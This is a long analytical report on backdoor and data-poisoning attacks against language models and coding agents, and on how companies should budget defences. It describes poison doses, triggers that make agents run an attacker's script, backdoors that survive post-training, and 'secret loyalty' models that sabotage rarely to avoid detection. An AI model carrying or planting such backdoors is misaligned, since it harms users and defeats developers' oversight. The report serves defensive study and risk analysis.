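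Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the share of training data that is poisoned hardly affects whether an attack works. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They poisoned each training set with 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish when they saw the trigger and wrote normally otherwise.

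For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data, far below the 10% to 30% common in older backdoor papers. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the extra clean text.

The researchers found the same pattern in two other settings. In one, a partly trained model learned to switch from English to German when the trigger appeared. In the other, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. They needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean ones as with 1,000.

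The planted behaviour is the main reason for caution. Gibberish is easy to learn, easy to measure and mostly harmless, though a website owner might use it to stop AI models from summarising a page. A backdoor that made a coding agent add a subtle security flaw would have to work in thousands of different programs, and Souly and colleagues do not know whether that would take more documents. They also didn't put their pretrained models through post-training, and they write that they "do not demonstrate any successful end-to-end poisoning attacks". When they continued training the German-switching models on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened.

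Frontier models are also larger than 13 billion parameters and learn from far more text. The number of poisoned documents needed stayed flat over the range tested, which is a reason to expect no sudden jump beyond it, but it is still a guess that the same number would work on the largest models.

A near-constant number also helps defenders, because a filter does not have to catch every poisoned page. If it removed 90% of them, an attacker who needed 250 would have to place 2,500. False alarms would do little harm, because a developer can discard a suspicious page without investigating it. Wrongly flagging one clean page in 1,000 would lose the developer 0.1% of its text. By contrast, the same error rate on Hugging Face's 3.27 million repositories would leave staff with more than 3,000 uploads to examine. It is unclear, however, whether any filter could catch 90% of pages that an attacker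 had written to look ordinary.

### A command that survived post-training

In a study from October 2026, Yiming Zhang and seven co-authors, most of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, pretrained three small models on 100 billion tokens, of which at most 0.1% were poisoned. They then used only clean data to train each model as an agent that runs commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to download and run a script from the attacker's web address.

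The researchers tested two kinds of trigger. One was an odd string of characters that the attacker would have to put somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear on Anthropic's own machines without further work by the attacker. They also compared two ways of writing the poisoned documents. The more effective was plain prose that looked like technical notes and stated that a certain path called for a certain command.

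| Model size | Success with the file path | Success with the odd string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Zhang's team gave the agent 32 tries at each request and counted a success if it produced the command at least once. An agent could therefore score 92.7% with an average success rate of only about 8% per try, and 10.5% with about 0.35%, although the real averages may be higher. An average of 8% would still be enough for an attacker whose trigger comes up thousands of times a day.

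The amount of poison matters as well. At 0.1%, the attacker has to get about 100 million tokens into the training data, or roughly 60,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. The 4-billion-parameter model still produced the command occasionally when the team cut the poison to 0.0005%, which is about 300 such documents. So an amount of poison that produced a dependable gibberish backdoor in Souly's study produced only a weak agent backdoor in Zhang's, though the two studies used different models and measures. All three of Zhang's models were trained on the same amount of text, so the results neither confirm nor contradict the finding that the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as training sets grow.

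Attack success rose with model size, which Zhang's team regards as a warning about frontier models. Three small models are weak evidence for that forecast, since even the largest is far smaller than a frontier model.

A developer that searched its training data for web addresses paired with an instruction to run something would also have a fair chance of noticing 60,000 documents that all contain the same unfamiliar address. The chance would be much smaller if there were only 300. Searching for transcripts of an AI assistant misbehaving would not help, because the prose version contains none.

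### Whether later training removes a backdoor

In 2024 Anthropic found that several kinds of safety training failed to remove planted behaviours from its test models. Microsoft cites this result as a reason for building its scanner, and most later work supports the finding. Anthropic did not plant the behaviours during pretraining, but *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a study of backdoors added by fine-tuning, cites separate evidence that the effects of poisoned pretraining data can survive later training even when the poison makes up only 0.01% to 0.1% of the data.

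Zhang's team tested the backdoor after each stage of training. It barely worked after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the format of a conversation. A developer that tested only the pretrained model would have seen little sign of it. The first round of post-training taught the model that format, and the backdoor appeared. For the file-path trigger in the largest model, the success rate was 92.0% after that round, 91.3% after training on human preferences about safety, and 92.7% after reinforcement learning, in which the model earns rewards for completing tasks.

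*Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) describes a backdoor that researchers planted by poisoning less than 1% of a fine-tuning dataset. The backdoor was almost dormant at first, but ordinary reinforcement learning, done with no malicious intent, made it stronger. This matters to frontier developers because they rely heavily on reinforcement learning to build agents.

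Souly and colleagues, however, saw backdoors fade slowly under continued clean training. They tested only three mixtures of poisoned and clean data, and they decline to say why the backdoors faded at different speeds across them. A frontier developer's post-training is also longer and more varied than anything in these experiments. It therefore seems too unpredictable for developers to count on it to remove a backdoor, or for attackers to count on a backdoor surviving it.

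### Poison in post-training data

An attacker who can reach the post-training data avoids most of this uncertainty, since less training remains that could remove the backdoor. Minnich and colleagues, in their November 2026 article for Microsoft, describe two ways a developer can end up with a poisoned coding agent. It may train its own agent on a poisoned dataset it has downloaded, or it may start from a checkpoint that someone else has poisoned. Either can lead to the agent running an attacker's code on the user's computer.

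A second study that month, *Kerkoporta* (2026), shows how such agents come about. It planted backdoors in coding agents with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters and tested them in three coding tools: Claude Code, Codex and Pi. One planted action deleted the agent's working files and ended the task. The training examples were about 2,400 coding tasks from a public collection, with solutions written by another AI model, and the fine-tuning ran on a single graphics processor. Many honest teams build agents from similar models and data, and few could read 2,400 long solutions line by line.

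These experiments are more directly relevant to smaller companies than to frontier developers, who prepare most of their post-training data privately but buy some of it. Souly and colleagues point out that companies often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, and that few people have studied how practical such an attack would be.

### A benchmark where every attack failed

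Research on poisoning has sometimes assumed that attackers have far more knowledge or access than is realistic. The clearest example comes from vertical federated learning, in which organisations that hold different facts about the same people train a model together without pooling their data. For example, an insurer might work with a fitness-tracker maker and a clinic to predict health risks. Each partner turns its records into lists of numbers and sends only those to the insurer. The insurer combines the lists, and only it knows the right answers, such as which customers later made a claim.

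A dishonest tracker company could try to plant a backdoor during training and later use it to get a bad risk approved. Earlier papers had reported that such attacks succeed almost every time. In *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed the published attacks and found that every one needed information the attacker would not normally have. Most needed at least one training record that the attacker knew belonged to the class it wanted to imitate. When they assumed that partners know nothing about the task, they found that "no existing attacks remain feasible". Success rates also fell sharply on more realistic datasets.

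That result is partly due to how strict the assumption is. A tracker company that signs a contract with an insurer can probably guess what the insurer wants to predict, and some of its customers may have mentioned being turned down. Zhao and colleagues also outline how a future attack might work without known answers, by grouping similar records and working out after launch what each group means. They have shown that the published attacks don't work as advertised, but not that the systems are safe.

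The finding doesn't carry over well to language models. In federated learning, the attacker controls the inputs but someone else holds the answers, whereas someone who poisons a web page writes both the trigger and the words that follow it. The habit of asking what an attacker would really know does carry over. Someone poisoning the web doesn't know which pages a developer will keep, how often the model will see them, or what post-training will follow. Zhang's team assumed an attacker with almost none of that knowledge, and the attack still worked, but they also assumed that the poisoned documents would get into the training data.

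### Who would want to poison a frontier model

Criminals have the least reason to poison training data. A password stealer pays off the same week, while a page published today might take many months to reach users through a model, or might never reach them. The criminal could not test the backdoor in advance or choose which developer copied the page, and the web address that the backdoor depends on would have to stay online the whole time.

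A government can wait longer than a criminal, and it may want things that a criminal couldn't sell. The file-path trigger might attract an intelligence service because everybody uses the same model, but the backdoor activates only on machines where a folder name includes a particular organisation's name. As with Flame and the Juniper intrusion, the attack would come through a trusted supplier, in this case one that serves a very large number of organisations at once. A state would still have to compare this with hacking the target directly, which states do routinely and which is faster and more reliable.

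Insiders are in the best position to plant a backdoor. Most of the obstacles in this section apply to outsiders. An employee who works on post-training could add a few examples, check that the backdoor works and try again if it doesn't. The ByteDance intern accused of sabotaging model training had that sort of access, although nobody has said that he planted a trigger. An intruder with an employee's stolen credentials also has it, as does a government that can pressure staff.

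### Secret loyalties

A model has a secret loyalty if it works for one person, company or government while appearing to serve all its users. It might give slightly worse legal advice to that party's opponents, or leave a weakness in the code it writes for a rival's network. The trigger is a whole kind of situation, much as it was for AISLE's models, which responded to any work on the Linux kernel.

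In a newsletter from the compute policy team at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Banerjee warns that poisoned examples can change a frontier model's behavior while "leaving no obvious fingerprints in the final model".

The experiments above planted much simpler behaviours than loyalty: gibberish, a switch to German, compliance with harmful requests and a handful of fixed commands. A loyal model would have to recognise when its master's interests were at stake, find a useful action and avoid getting caught. More capable models would be better at all three, but it's unclear whether a few hundred poisoned documents could teach loyalty, and an attacker who wanted it would probably need to be inside the company.

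The model would also have to avoid detection every time it acted. If each act of sabotage had a 1% chance of being noticed, a model that committed 100 of them would have a 63% chance of being caught at least once. A patient attacker would therefore have the model act rarely, which would reduce both the risk of exposure and the danger.

People worry most about models helping to build their successors. Models now write training code, produce examples for new models to learn from and grade the results. In principle, a disloyal model could pass its loyalty on, so a single successful attack would outlast the model it started in. This usually wouldn't happen by accident, because a new model trained on an older one's answers picks up what those answers contain, and if the trigger never came up, they contain nothing unusual. The older model would have to plant the poison deliberately, in data that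 the developer's staff and other models also examine. Nobody has shown a model doing that from start to finish in a real development process, but it becomes easier as developers hand more of this work to models with less human review.

### Whether high stakes make up for a low probability

Suppose a control costs $100,000 and stops half of all attempts to plant a backdoor. For a company that would lose $2 million to a backdoor, the control pays for itself only if the chance of an attack is at least one in 10. For a frontier model that would cause $10 billion of harm across all its users if poisoned, the same control is worthwhile if the chance is at least one in 50,000.

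The loss figures are invented, but the gap between them is realistic enough to explain why the two sides of this dispute often fail to address each other's arguments. It also explains why Raff and colleagues could reasonably advise successful model suppliers differently than they advise average companies.

Customers would bear most of that $10 billion loss. If the developer expected to bear only 5% of it, the control would seem worthwhile to it only if the probability were at least one in 2,500. A developer that considers only its own losses will therefore spend too little, so large customers and governments have reason to ask how it protects its training data.

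However, a large enough imagined loss would justify any amount of spending on any threat with a probability above zero, and the same reasoning applies to stolen weights, ordinary break-ins and every other way of harming a frontier developer. Poisoning deserves a share of the budget because each step of an attack has worked in an experiment, even if nobody has combined them against a real frontier model. The money also has to go to defenses that work. Microsoft has tested its scanner only on much smaller models, so a frontier developer should treat it as experimental.

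Controls on people and records are a safer choice. A developer can require a second person to approve any change to post-training data, log who made it, and keep a fingerprint of every dataset it buys. These measures address insiders, the most likely source of a successful attack, and don't depend on guessing the trigger. Filtering web text for unfamiliar addresses and odd repeated strings adds little work to the cleaning that developers have to do anyway. Tests for planted behaviour should come after post-training, because Zhang's team could see little before it.

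Anthropic researchers co-wrote two of the main studies, so at least one frontier developer takes the threat seriously enough to investigate it in public. Souly and colleagues defended publishing their findings by noting that the attacker must choose the poison first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model. However, publishing research doesn't commit a company to screening its own data in any particular way, and customers who rent a model have no way to check how it does so.

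The same argument suggests keeping the training data. An attacker who poisons a developer's training run leaves the poisoned examples in the developer's files, whereas one who uploads a backdoored model can discard them. If a model later behaves strangely in response to a certain phrase, a developer that has kept an exact copy of the data can search for the phrase and find out where it came from. A developer that has deleted the data, or fetched it from live web pages without storing it, would have only the weights to examine.

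## Whether early preparation takes money from observed threats

Spending on a tool that only looks for backdoors takes money from the defence against stolen passwords and malware. The argument for putting observed attacks first depends on this trade-off, which is much smaller for measures that also limit attacks companies already face, such as restricting what an AI agent may do.

### Where the money comes from

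The most direct evidence on whether AI-related security work takes money from other defenses is in RH-ISAC's *CISO Benchmark 2026*. RH-ISAC is an association through which retailers, hotels and restaurants share information about threats. In December 2025, it asked 201 heads of security how AI-related security work was affecting their budgets. Of these, 42% reported no meaningful effect, 28% were moving existing money without increasing the total, and 26% had moderately larger budgets. Only 3% said the work was reducing other security investments.

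RH-ISAC does not report what the 28% took the money from. It could have come from patching or from conference travel. "AI-related security work" also covers far more than backdoors. When asked about their main worries, 74% of respondents chose leaks through public AI tools, while 29% chose an answer that combined model poisoning with prompt injection.

Other surveys offer weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Thales (2026), which sells security products, reports that 53% of organisations pay for AI security out of their existing security budgets. THE Journal's *AI Security Spend Surges While Traditional Security Budgets Shrink* (2025), which covers an earlier Thales study, lists a loss of focus on existing infrastructure among the dangers. The only dollar figures come from an investor, Felicis, whose *CISOs have budget for AI security* reports that 78% of the security chiefs surveyed had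 a separate budget for securing AI, mostly between $100,000 and $1 million. A $40,000 backdoor scanner would use between 4% and 40% of a budget in that range.

Staff time may be scarcer than money. In the RH-ISAC survey, 58% of companies with revenue under $2 billion had at most five security staff, including contractors. If someone on a team that small spends a week on a free scanner's false alarms, there may be nobody to patch servers that week.

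So displacement does happen, though most security chiefs do not report it. How much it matters depends on what the company buys.

### Measures that work against both

KIberblick advises readers to follow the link from a developer's own website instead of searching a model site by name, and to check the account behind an upload as well as the site. Someone who did this would have avoided the fake OpenAI release and would also avoid a stranger's backdoored copy of a popular model. It doesn't help if the developer's own release is bad or an intruder has taken over the developer's account. Knowing who uploaded a model also reveals little about how they made it. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 7.1% of 1.9 million models on Hugging Face declared their training datasets.

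**Signed files.** *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, recommends checking a model's digital signature after download and again just before loading it. These checks catch a file that an intruder has swapped on the host's servers or inside the company, whether the replacement contains malware or a backdoor. But a valid signature does not show that the file was safe when the developer signed it. An insider can alter the model before it is signed, and someone who steals the signing key can sign a malicious file.

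The signature also has to cover the whole release. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works because developers often sign the weights but not the templates and accompanying code. Signing everything and checking the signature when the model runs would prevent the attack.

Compressed models are harder to cover because the person who compresses a model is usually not its developer. A dishonest converter can validly sign a backdoored file (Liu and Tsai, 2026, *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*). To show that a compressed file came from the developer's weights, someone has to repeat the compression and get an identical file. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories in August 2026, and none recorded enough information for an outsider to do this. The problem looks fixable, since they reproduced seven of eight compressed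 files exactly in a trial on four repositories after supplying two kinds of missing settings. But even an exact match would not expose a backdoor that honest compression activates, as in *Mind the Gap*.

Signing tools are free. *Position* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) proposes using one of them, Sigstore, to sign models. NVIDIA has signed every model in its catalogue since March 2025. Ordinary programmers have been slower to adopt signing. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) examined 399,520 code changes that people had submitted themselves and found correct signatures on 9.65%.

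An agent whose permissions prevent it from contacting unknown websites cannot download an attacker's script, whether the instruction came from a backdoor in the weights, an altered template or a malicious web page. This restriction would have stopped the timdedid attack. Restricted permissions do not stop malware that runs when the model file loads, because that code does not go through the agent. They also fail when the harmful act is one the agent is supposed to perform. For example, a coding agent has to be able to write code, and a backdoor can make it write insecure code.

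A company can run a downloaded model on a machine that holds no passwords and has no internet connection. Malware or a hijacked agent on that machine has little to steal and nowhere to send it. But useful agents need access to other systems, and each exception to the isolation, such as a connection to the company's code, gives an attacker some access too. Isolation also does not help once someone copies a sabotaged answer off the machine.

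Replacing a downloaded file's template with a reviewed one would have removed both the timdedid backdoor and Mir2k's printed command, although Mir2k's trojan would still have been in the file. The work is modest, since Splunk needed only about the first 20 MB of each file and about ten seconds per repository to extract templates. Replacing a template can also help against other attacks, such as jailbreaks. Fogel reports that a hardened template, combined with a safety-oriented system prompt, improved models' refusal of jailbreaks by an average of 12.5%. Neither measure affects a backdoor in the weights.

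### Raff's signed records and rollback

A company that trains its own models can also sign its training data, which Raff and colleagues recommend instead of attack-resistant models. When a worker labels a picture, the company signs the picture and label together. If an intruder later changes either one, the signature no longer matches. The same check catches accidental corruption, so it is useful even if nobody tries to plant a backdoor.

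An attacker can still alter the picture before anyone labels it, get hired as a labeller, or both. The attack is harder to carry out if the altered picture is labelled correctly. Giving each picture to several workers makes a dishonest worker easier to notice. In all of these cases the attacker affects only new data, so the company can return to an earlier version and retrain, which is called rollback. Rollback works only if the company has kept the earlier version and can tell roughly when the poisoning began.

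Signed records are less useful for text copied from the web. If a page was already poisoned when the developer collected and signed it, the poisoned text will still pass the signature check. The records would be more useful for a frontier developer's post-training data, since people or models prepare those examples one at a time.

Raff and colleagues also advise companies to check a random sample of their models' predictions. This gives a company a data-based estimate of how common attacks are, which is needed to use the researchers' break-even model. But random checks are a poor way to find a backdoor that an attacker rarely uses. If one input in a million contains the trigger, a check of 10,000 random inputs has about a 1% chance of including one that does.

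### Tools for one technique

Weight scanners and trigger-recovery programs work only against backdoors, so the risk of backdoors alone has to justify their cost. They also need someone who can interpret the results. Appel cites a study of machine-learning practitioners in which 24% had not heard of any of the common attacks the researchers named. Practitioners without that knowledge could still remove an agent's access to the company's passwords.

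Whether a tool is general or specialised depends partly on how a company uses it. Comparing a model's weights with the original can reveal a Lazarus edit, and it will also show that someone has swapped the file. But comparing the two files' hashes would reveal the swap at almost no cost, so the extra money spent on comparing weights is still spent on defending against the backdoor.

### A rule for buying a control

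The earlier calculation for scanning a single download extends to a control that works against several threats. For each threat, let *p* be the chance of an attack in a year, *L* the loss it would cause and *s* the share of that loss the control prevents. A control with an annual cost of *C*, including staff time, is worth buying if

p₁ × L₁ × s₁ + p₂ × L₂ × s₂ + … > C.

The figures in these examples are illustrative. A weight scanner that costs $40,000 a year and prevents 30% of a $5 million loss would save $1.5 million if an attack came, so it pays for itself only if the chance of an attack is at least 2.7% a year.

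Now suppose that isolating the company's AI machines costs $60,000 a year and halves the losses from both file-borne malware and backdoors:

| Threat | Chance per year | Loss | Share prevented | Value per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed malware | 10% | $1 million | 50% | $50,000 |
| Unseen backdoor | 0.5% | $5 million | 50% | $12,500 |
| Total | | | | $62,500 |

Isolation is worth buying, but only because it also works against the backdoor. Its protection against the malware is worth $50,000, which is $10,000 less than it costs, so a company that counted only observed threats would turn it down. Protection against the backdoor makes up the difference if the annual probability of a backdoor attack is above 0.4%. At the 0.5% in the table, the scanner would be worth $7,500, less than a fifth of its price.

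Isolation is only barely worth buying. If it prevented 45% of the losses instead of half, it would be worth $56,250 and the company should not buy it. Nobody has good data on the share of losses that isolation prevents, and a vendor can easily make a product look worthwhile by assuming a high one.

Controls also overlap. Once isolation has halved the loss from a backdoor, the scanner can reduce only the remaining $2.5 million, so the chance of an attack would have to reach 5.3% for the scanner to pay for itself. A company that evaluates each product separately will therefore buy too many.

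A team with a fixed budget should also compare a measure that passes the test with other uses of the money. If spending $60,000 to fix known flaws would prevent $200,000 in expected losses, the team should do that before isolating anything. People who want to defend against observed attacks first are right about this, and the poor record on fixing known flaws suggests that many companies still have such work to do.

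### When waiting is cheap

A company can also wait for the first sighting and buy a defence then. It spends nothing on the control until that day, and by then it knows which technique attackers have chosen. But it may suffer damage before it can respond.

Suppose a technique has a 2% chance of coming into use this year, a successful attack would cost the company $5 million, and a $5,000 measure taken now would prevent it. If attackers using the technique would have a one-in-1,000 chance of hitting the company before it responds, waiting costs $100 a year on average, and the company should wait. If they would have a one-in-10 chance, waiting costs $10,000 and the company should take the $5,000 measure now, but it should not buy a $40,000 scanner, which would cost more than the expected loss.

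The November template malware was relatively cheap to deal with. Düzgün found it within days and published fingerprints of the files, so companies could search their machines for even renamed copies. Clean-up still had a cost for some, because disabling a repository does not remove files already downloaded. KIberblick advises anyone whose computer ran the trojan to rebuild the system and change their passwords from a clean device.

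Waiting to prepare until an attack is observed would cost more if the backdoor were in a model's weights. A published fingerprint matches only exact copies of a file, so the company would also have to identify which of its compressed or retrained models came from the bad one. Fewer than a third of the models counted in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* named the model they were based on.

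Model files can also stay in use long after a public warning. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched public code for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged. They found 3,757 of them, in more than 5,000 projects. One flagged model, a sentiment classifier, appeared in 449 projects and had 24 other models built on it. They also looked for recurring patterns in how the code used such models, and none included a check of where the model came from. Some flagged models may not be malicious, and some of the code may no longer be run, but the findings suggest that many companies would respond slowly to a warning about a backdoored model.

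It makes sense for a company to do early what it cannot do later, such as recording where each model came from and keeping the original file. The company can put off buying a detector, since a later one may be better and cheaper, and will have real attacks to train on. KIberblick also suggests giving the whole team one checked version from an internal store. That makes a bad model easier to find later, but if the check missed something, everyone has the bad model.

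### Four defenders

A company that only rents models over the internet has no weights to scan. It should still restrict what its agents can do, since a rented model can follow instructions on a malicious web page and could in principle have a backdoor from poisoned training data. The company should also check that it downloads no models, including as part of ordinary programs. Nguyen and colleagues linked 185 software packages to flagged models.

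**A company that runs community models with agents**, as in the examples above, should first restrict permissions, use approved templates and keep records. It should then isolate the machines if the expected reduction in losses justifies the cost. Most such companies should not buy the scanner, except those with far more to lose. If a backdoor would cost a company $50 million instead of $5 million, the scanner is worth $75,000 a year even at a 0.5% chance of attack, as long as nothing else has already reduced the loss.

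A model host can check a file once for everyone who downloads it. Template checks are an easy choice. At Splunk's rate of ten seconds per repository, checking the 226,310 GGUF repositories that Düzgün counted would take about 26 days, and checking new uploads would take much less time.

Scanning weights is harder to justify for a whole site. At $2 a model, checking all 3.27 million repositories would cost about $6.5 million. Scanning only the 10,000 most downloaded modified models would cost $20,000, plus $100,000 if it raised 200 false alarms that each took $500 of staff time. The smaller scan may still be worthwhile, because every other defender could use the results. The host would pay for it while its users got most of the benefit, so the host may need outside pressure or money. Signing might come sooner. Stokel-Walker reports that NVIDIA, which already signs its own models, has bought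 Hugging Face.

**A frontier developer** has the strongest reason to pay for specialised research. If an attack could cause $10 billion of harm across its users, a $1 million programme that prevented only 2% of that harm would cover its cost at a 0.5% annual chance of attack. Waiting is also expensive, because customers may have built the model into thousands of products before anyone notices a backdoor, and the developer may have to retrain it. Signed records of post-training data and a clean earlier version of the model would shorten that work. The general measures should still come first, since strict limits on access to the company's systems also protect the model's weights from theft.

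## Which techniques are likeliest to be used next, and what would signal it

The decision to buy a backdoor check depends on the chance of an attack, but nobody has measured that chance for techniques that have never been seen in one. The best alternative is to rank the techniques by how likely they seem. The most likely to appear next is a weight-level backdoor in a model or adapter that an attacker uploads for anyone to download. Making one costs less than $100, uploading it requires only a free account, and attackers already use the same sites and bait to deliver malware.

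### Six techniques in order

The scores in the table are judgements, not measurements. They run from 0 to 3, and higher is better for the attacker. "Survival" is how well the backdoor keeps working after other people retrain, compress or merge the model. "Gain" is what the attacker gets that a simpler method would not provide.

| Rank | Technique | Access | Cost | Survival | Gain | Signs of interest | Main reason for its place |
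|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Backdoored community models and adapters | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Attackers already upload malicious models |
| 2 | Poisoned post-training datasets | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Little later training remains to weaken the backdoor |
| 3 | Poisoned web data aimed at frontier models | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | The attacker can't tell whether a developer will use the page |
| 4 | Backdoors activated by quantization or hardware | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Few defenders inspect weights, so extra stealth gains little |
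| 5 | Physical triggers against cameras | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | A mask is simpler |
| 6 | Federated-learning attacks | 0 | 1 | ? | 0 | 0 | The attacker has to be a known business partner |

Community models rank first under any weighting because they score at least as high as every other technique in every column. The rest of the ranking depends more on the weights. For example, quantization- and hardware-activated backdoors would move up to second place if access counted far more than the other columns.

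Attackers will probably backdoor whole models before adapters, because people who want a local chatbot usually download one finished file, and defenders can inspect a separate adapter on its own. The evidence on whether backdoors survive later changes to a model is mixed. Tanveer found that one edited model still produced its planted text after mild pruning, which removes a small share of the weights, but cautions against assuming that a backdoor will survive retraining, merging or conversion.

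People who upload malicious models have built everything a backdoor attack needs except the backdoor, which is why attacker interest scores 1 instead of 0. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) describes fake models on Hugging Face that mined cryptocurrency for an attacker. One of the most popular contained no neural network, so its maker didn't need a working model to attract downloads.

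Minnich and colleagues describe two routes to a hijacked coding agent, a poisoned post-training dataset and a poisoned checkpoint. The checkpoint is the shorter route. An attacker can publish a poisoned dataset as easily as a model, and a malware scanner will find nothing in plain text, but somebody then has to choose that dataset, train a model on it and give the model access to something worth stealing.

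Poisoned web pages are cheap to publish, so a crude attempt may be discovered before anyone succeeds. But it would be hard to recognise, because attackers already hide instructions on web pages for AI agents to read, and a page meant to poison a model's training could look much the same.

Attacks on federated learning come last because the attacker would first have to become the victim's contracted partner. Zhao and colleagues found that the published attacks also need information such a partner would not normally have. The question mark is there because their results don't show how well these backdoors survive later changes to the model.

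### Physical triggers against cameras

A physical trigger is an object that activates a backdoor when a camera sees it, like the Post-it note on Gu and colleagues' stop sign, so the attacker does not have to tamper with the camera's pictures. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) tested physical triggers on face recognition in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*. They took 3,205 photographs of 10 volunteers, and most of the photographs showed one of seven objects: stickers, sunglasses, two kinds of temporary tattoo, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. They labelled pictures of people wearing a given object as one chosen volunteer and used them in training three existing face-recognition networks. This was meant to make the networks identify anyone wearing the object as that volunteer.

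When a quarter of the training data was poisoned, sunglasses triggered the backdoor at least 94% of the time on all three networks. Earrings did worst on two of the three, at 58% and 69%, because the networks rely mostly on the centre of the face. Four leading backdoor defences of the time failed to work as expected. The attack's effect on ordinary photographs varied by object. Stickers cut accuracy from about 100% to 90% on two of the networks, which a careful buyer might notice, although Wenger and colleagues describe the attack's effect as negligible.

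The attack required poisoning 15% to 25% of the training data, using photographs of the people in the system wearing the object. For a system trained on a million photographs, that would mean planting at least 150,000, though a larger system might need a smaller share. The experiment was closer in scale to a face-recognition lock for a ten-person office, but whoever controls that lock's photographs could register an intruder under an employee's name instead. An attacker could also avoid poisoning the data by persuading the camera's owner to install a model that already has the backdoor.

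No well-known case has followed in which someone used an object to activate a planted backdoor in a working camera system.

### How the order differs for criminals and states

The table fits criminals better than states. In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*, John Hultquist of Google's threat-intelligence group predicts that criminals "will gravitate to attacks that are faster than we can respond to". If he is right, they are less likely to use methods that require waiting for someone else to train a model.

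A state attacker can be patient and may want to reach one particular victim. Its first choice would probably be to poison post-training data, which a recruited employee or contractor could supply. A backdoored community model aimed at one organisation would come second. Hardware-activated backdoors would move up to third, ahead of web poisoning, because states are more likely than criminals to attack targets that test their models. Physical triggers and attacks on federated learning would probably stay at the bottom.

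Public evidence shows that states and criminals target AI models mainly to steal them. Infosecurity Magazine describes a Chinese state group that targeted AI research at academic, medical and military institutions in North America, and extortion gangs that stole models and threatened to publish them. An intruder who can copy a model may also be able to replace it, so some attackers probably could have planted a backdoor, though these accounts give no sign that any did.

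Google's other 2026 reports also describe simpler attacks. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) lists 12 ATLAS techniques that the group had seen attackers use, and none is poisoning a model or its training data. The only supply-chain entry concerns software. In March, a criminal group claimed responsibility for altering several popular programs, including LiteLLM, which connects companies to AI models. The criminals used the altered programs to steal cloud passwords and keys. The list covers only activity described in that edition, so it is modest evidence that attackers are not poisoning models.

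In November, Google reported that attackers were using AI agents to carry out whole stages of a break-in. Google says these tools "trade stealth for velocity" (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). A weight-level backdoor usually gives up speed for stealth. Warnings about abliterated models often concern a danger other than hidden triggers. Stokel-Walker quotes CrowdStrike's chief executive calling such models "certainly problematic", but he was worried about criminals using them to attack others.

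### Five signals and their false alarms

The delays in this table are estimates, counted from the first malicious use.

| Signal | Who would probably see it first | Likely delay | What people could mistake for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recovered model with a malicious trigger in its weights | A model host, security firm or lone researcher | Days or weeks for theft, years for sabotage | A research upload, a natural Trojan or an altered template |
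| Backdoored models or kits for sale | Firms that monitor criminal forums | Weeks, if the seller advertises | AI attack tools and false advertising |
| Attackers on model-sharing sites moving from malware to weights | A host that scans every upload | Several months | Malware stored among the weights |
| An advisory or threat report naming an attacker | Government or private investigators | Three months or more | A general warning about poisoning |
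| A confirmed victim | The victim's own investigators | Months, and possibly never in public | An ordinary break-in, or a test that went wrong |

A recovered model would be the strongest signal because other people could test the file. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that frontier AI agents can identify unusual weight edits, so someone working alone might find the first case, as Düzgün did with templates. A scanner's warning would not be enough, since Tanveer's scanner marked every clean model suspicious. The finder should show that the trigger works repeatedly and that the original model ignores it. The behaviour should also remain when the suspect weights run with a clean template, because an altered template could otherwise be mistaken for a weight-level backdoor.

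A few dozen mentions of backdoored models on criminal forums would prove little, because Flashpoint, which monitors such forums, counted more than 22 million posts about AI and crime in the first half of 2026. The forum users in ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* mostly want to misuse existing models, because that is "cheaper, faster, and more reliable" than building their own. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) likewise describes criminals using AI to speed up routine work such as writing phishing messages.

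Sellers also exaggerate. The security firm Trellix found an attack tool called APEX AI advertised on a forum but could not verify that it worked as claimed, and Sophos had not validated the tools in the adverts it collected. Even a working tool of this kind uses AI to attack companies rather than planting backdoors in models. To confirm that a backdoor kit works, an investigator would have to obtain it and use it to plant a backdoor in a clean model.

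The first kit may never go on sale. Markovic reports that several groups have broken into systems with free tools made for authorised testing, including ARTEX, the agent behind the uploads that JFrog caught in November. Criminals could likewise get hold of a free tool for testing backdoor defences. Check Point Research (2026) found that skilled attackers leave far fewer traces on open forums, which makes them harder to follow.

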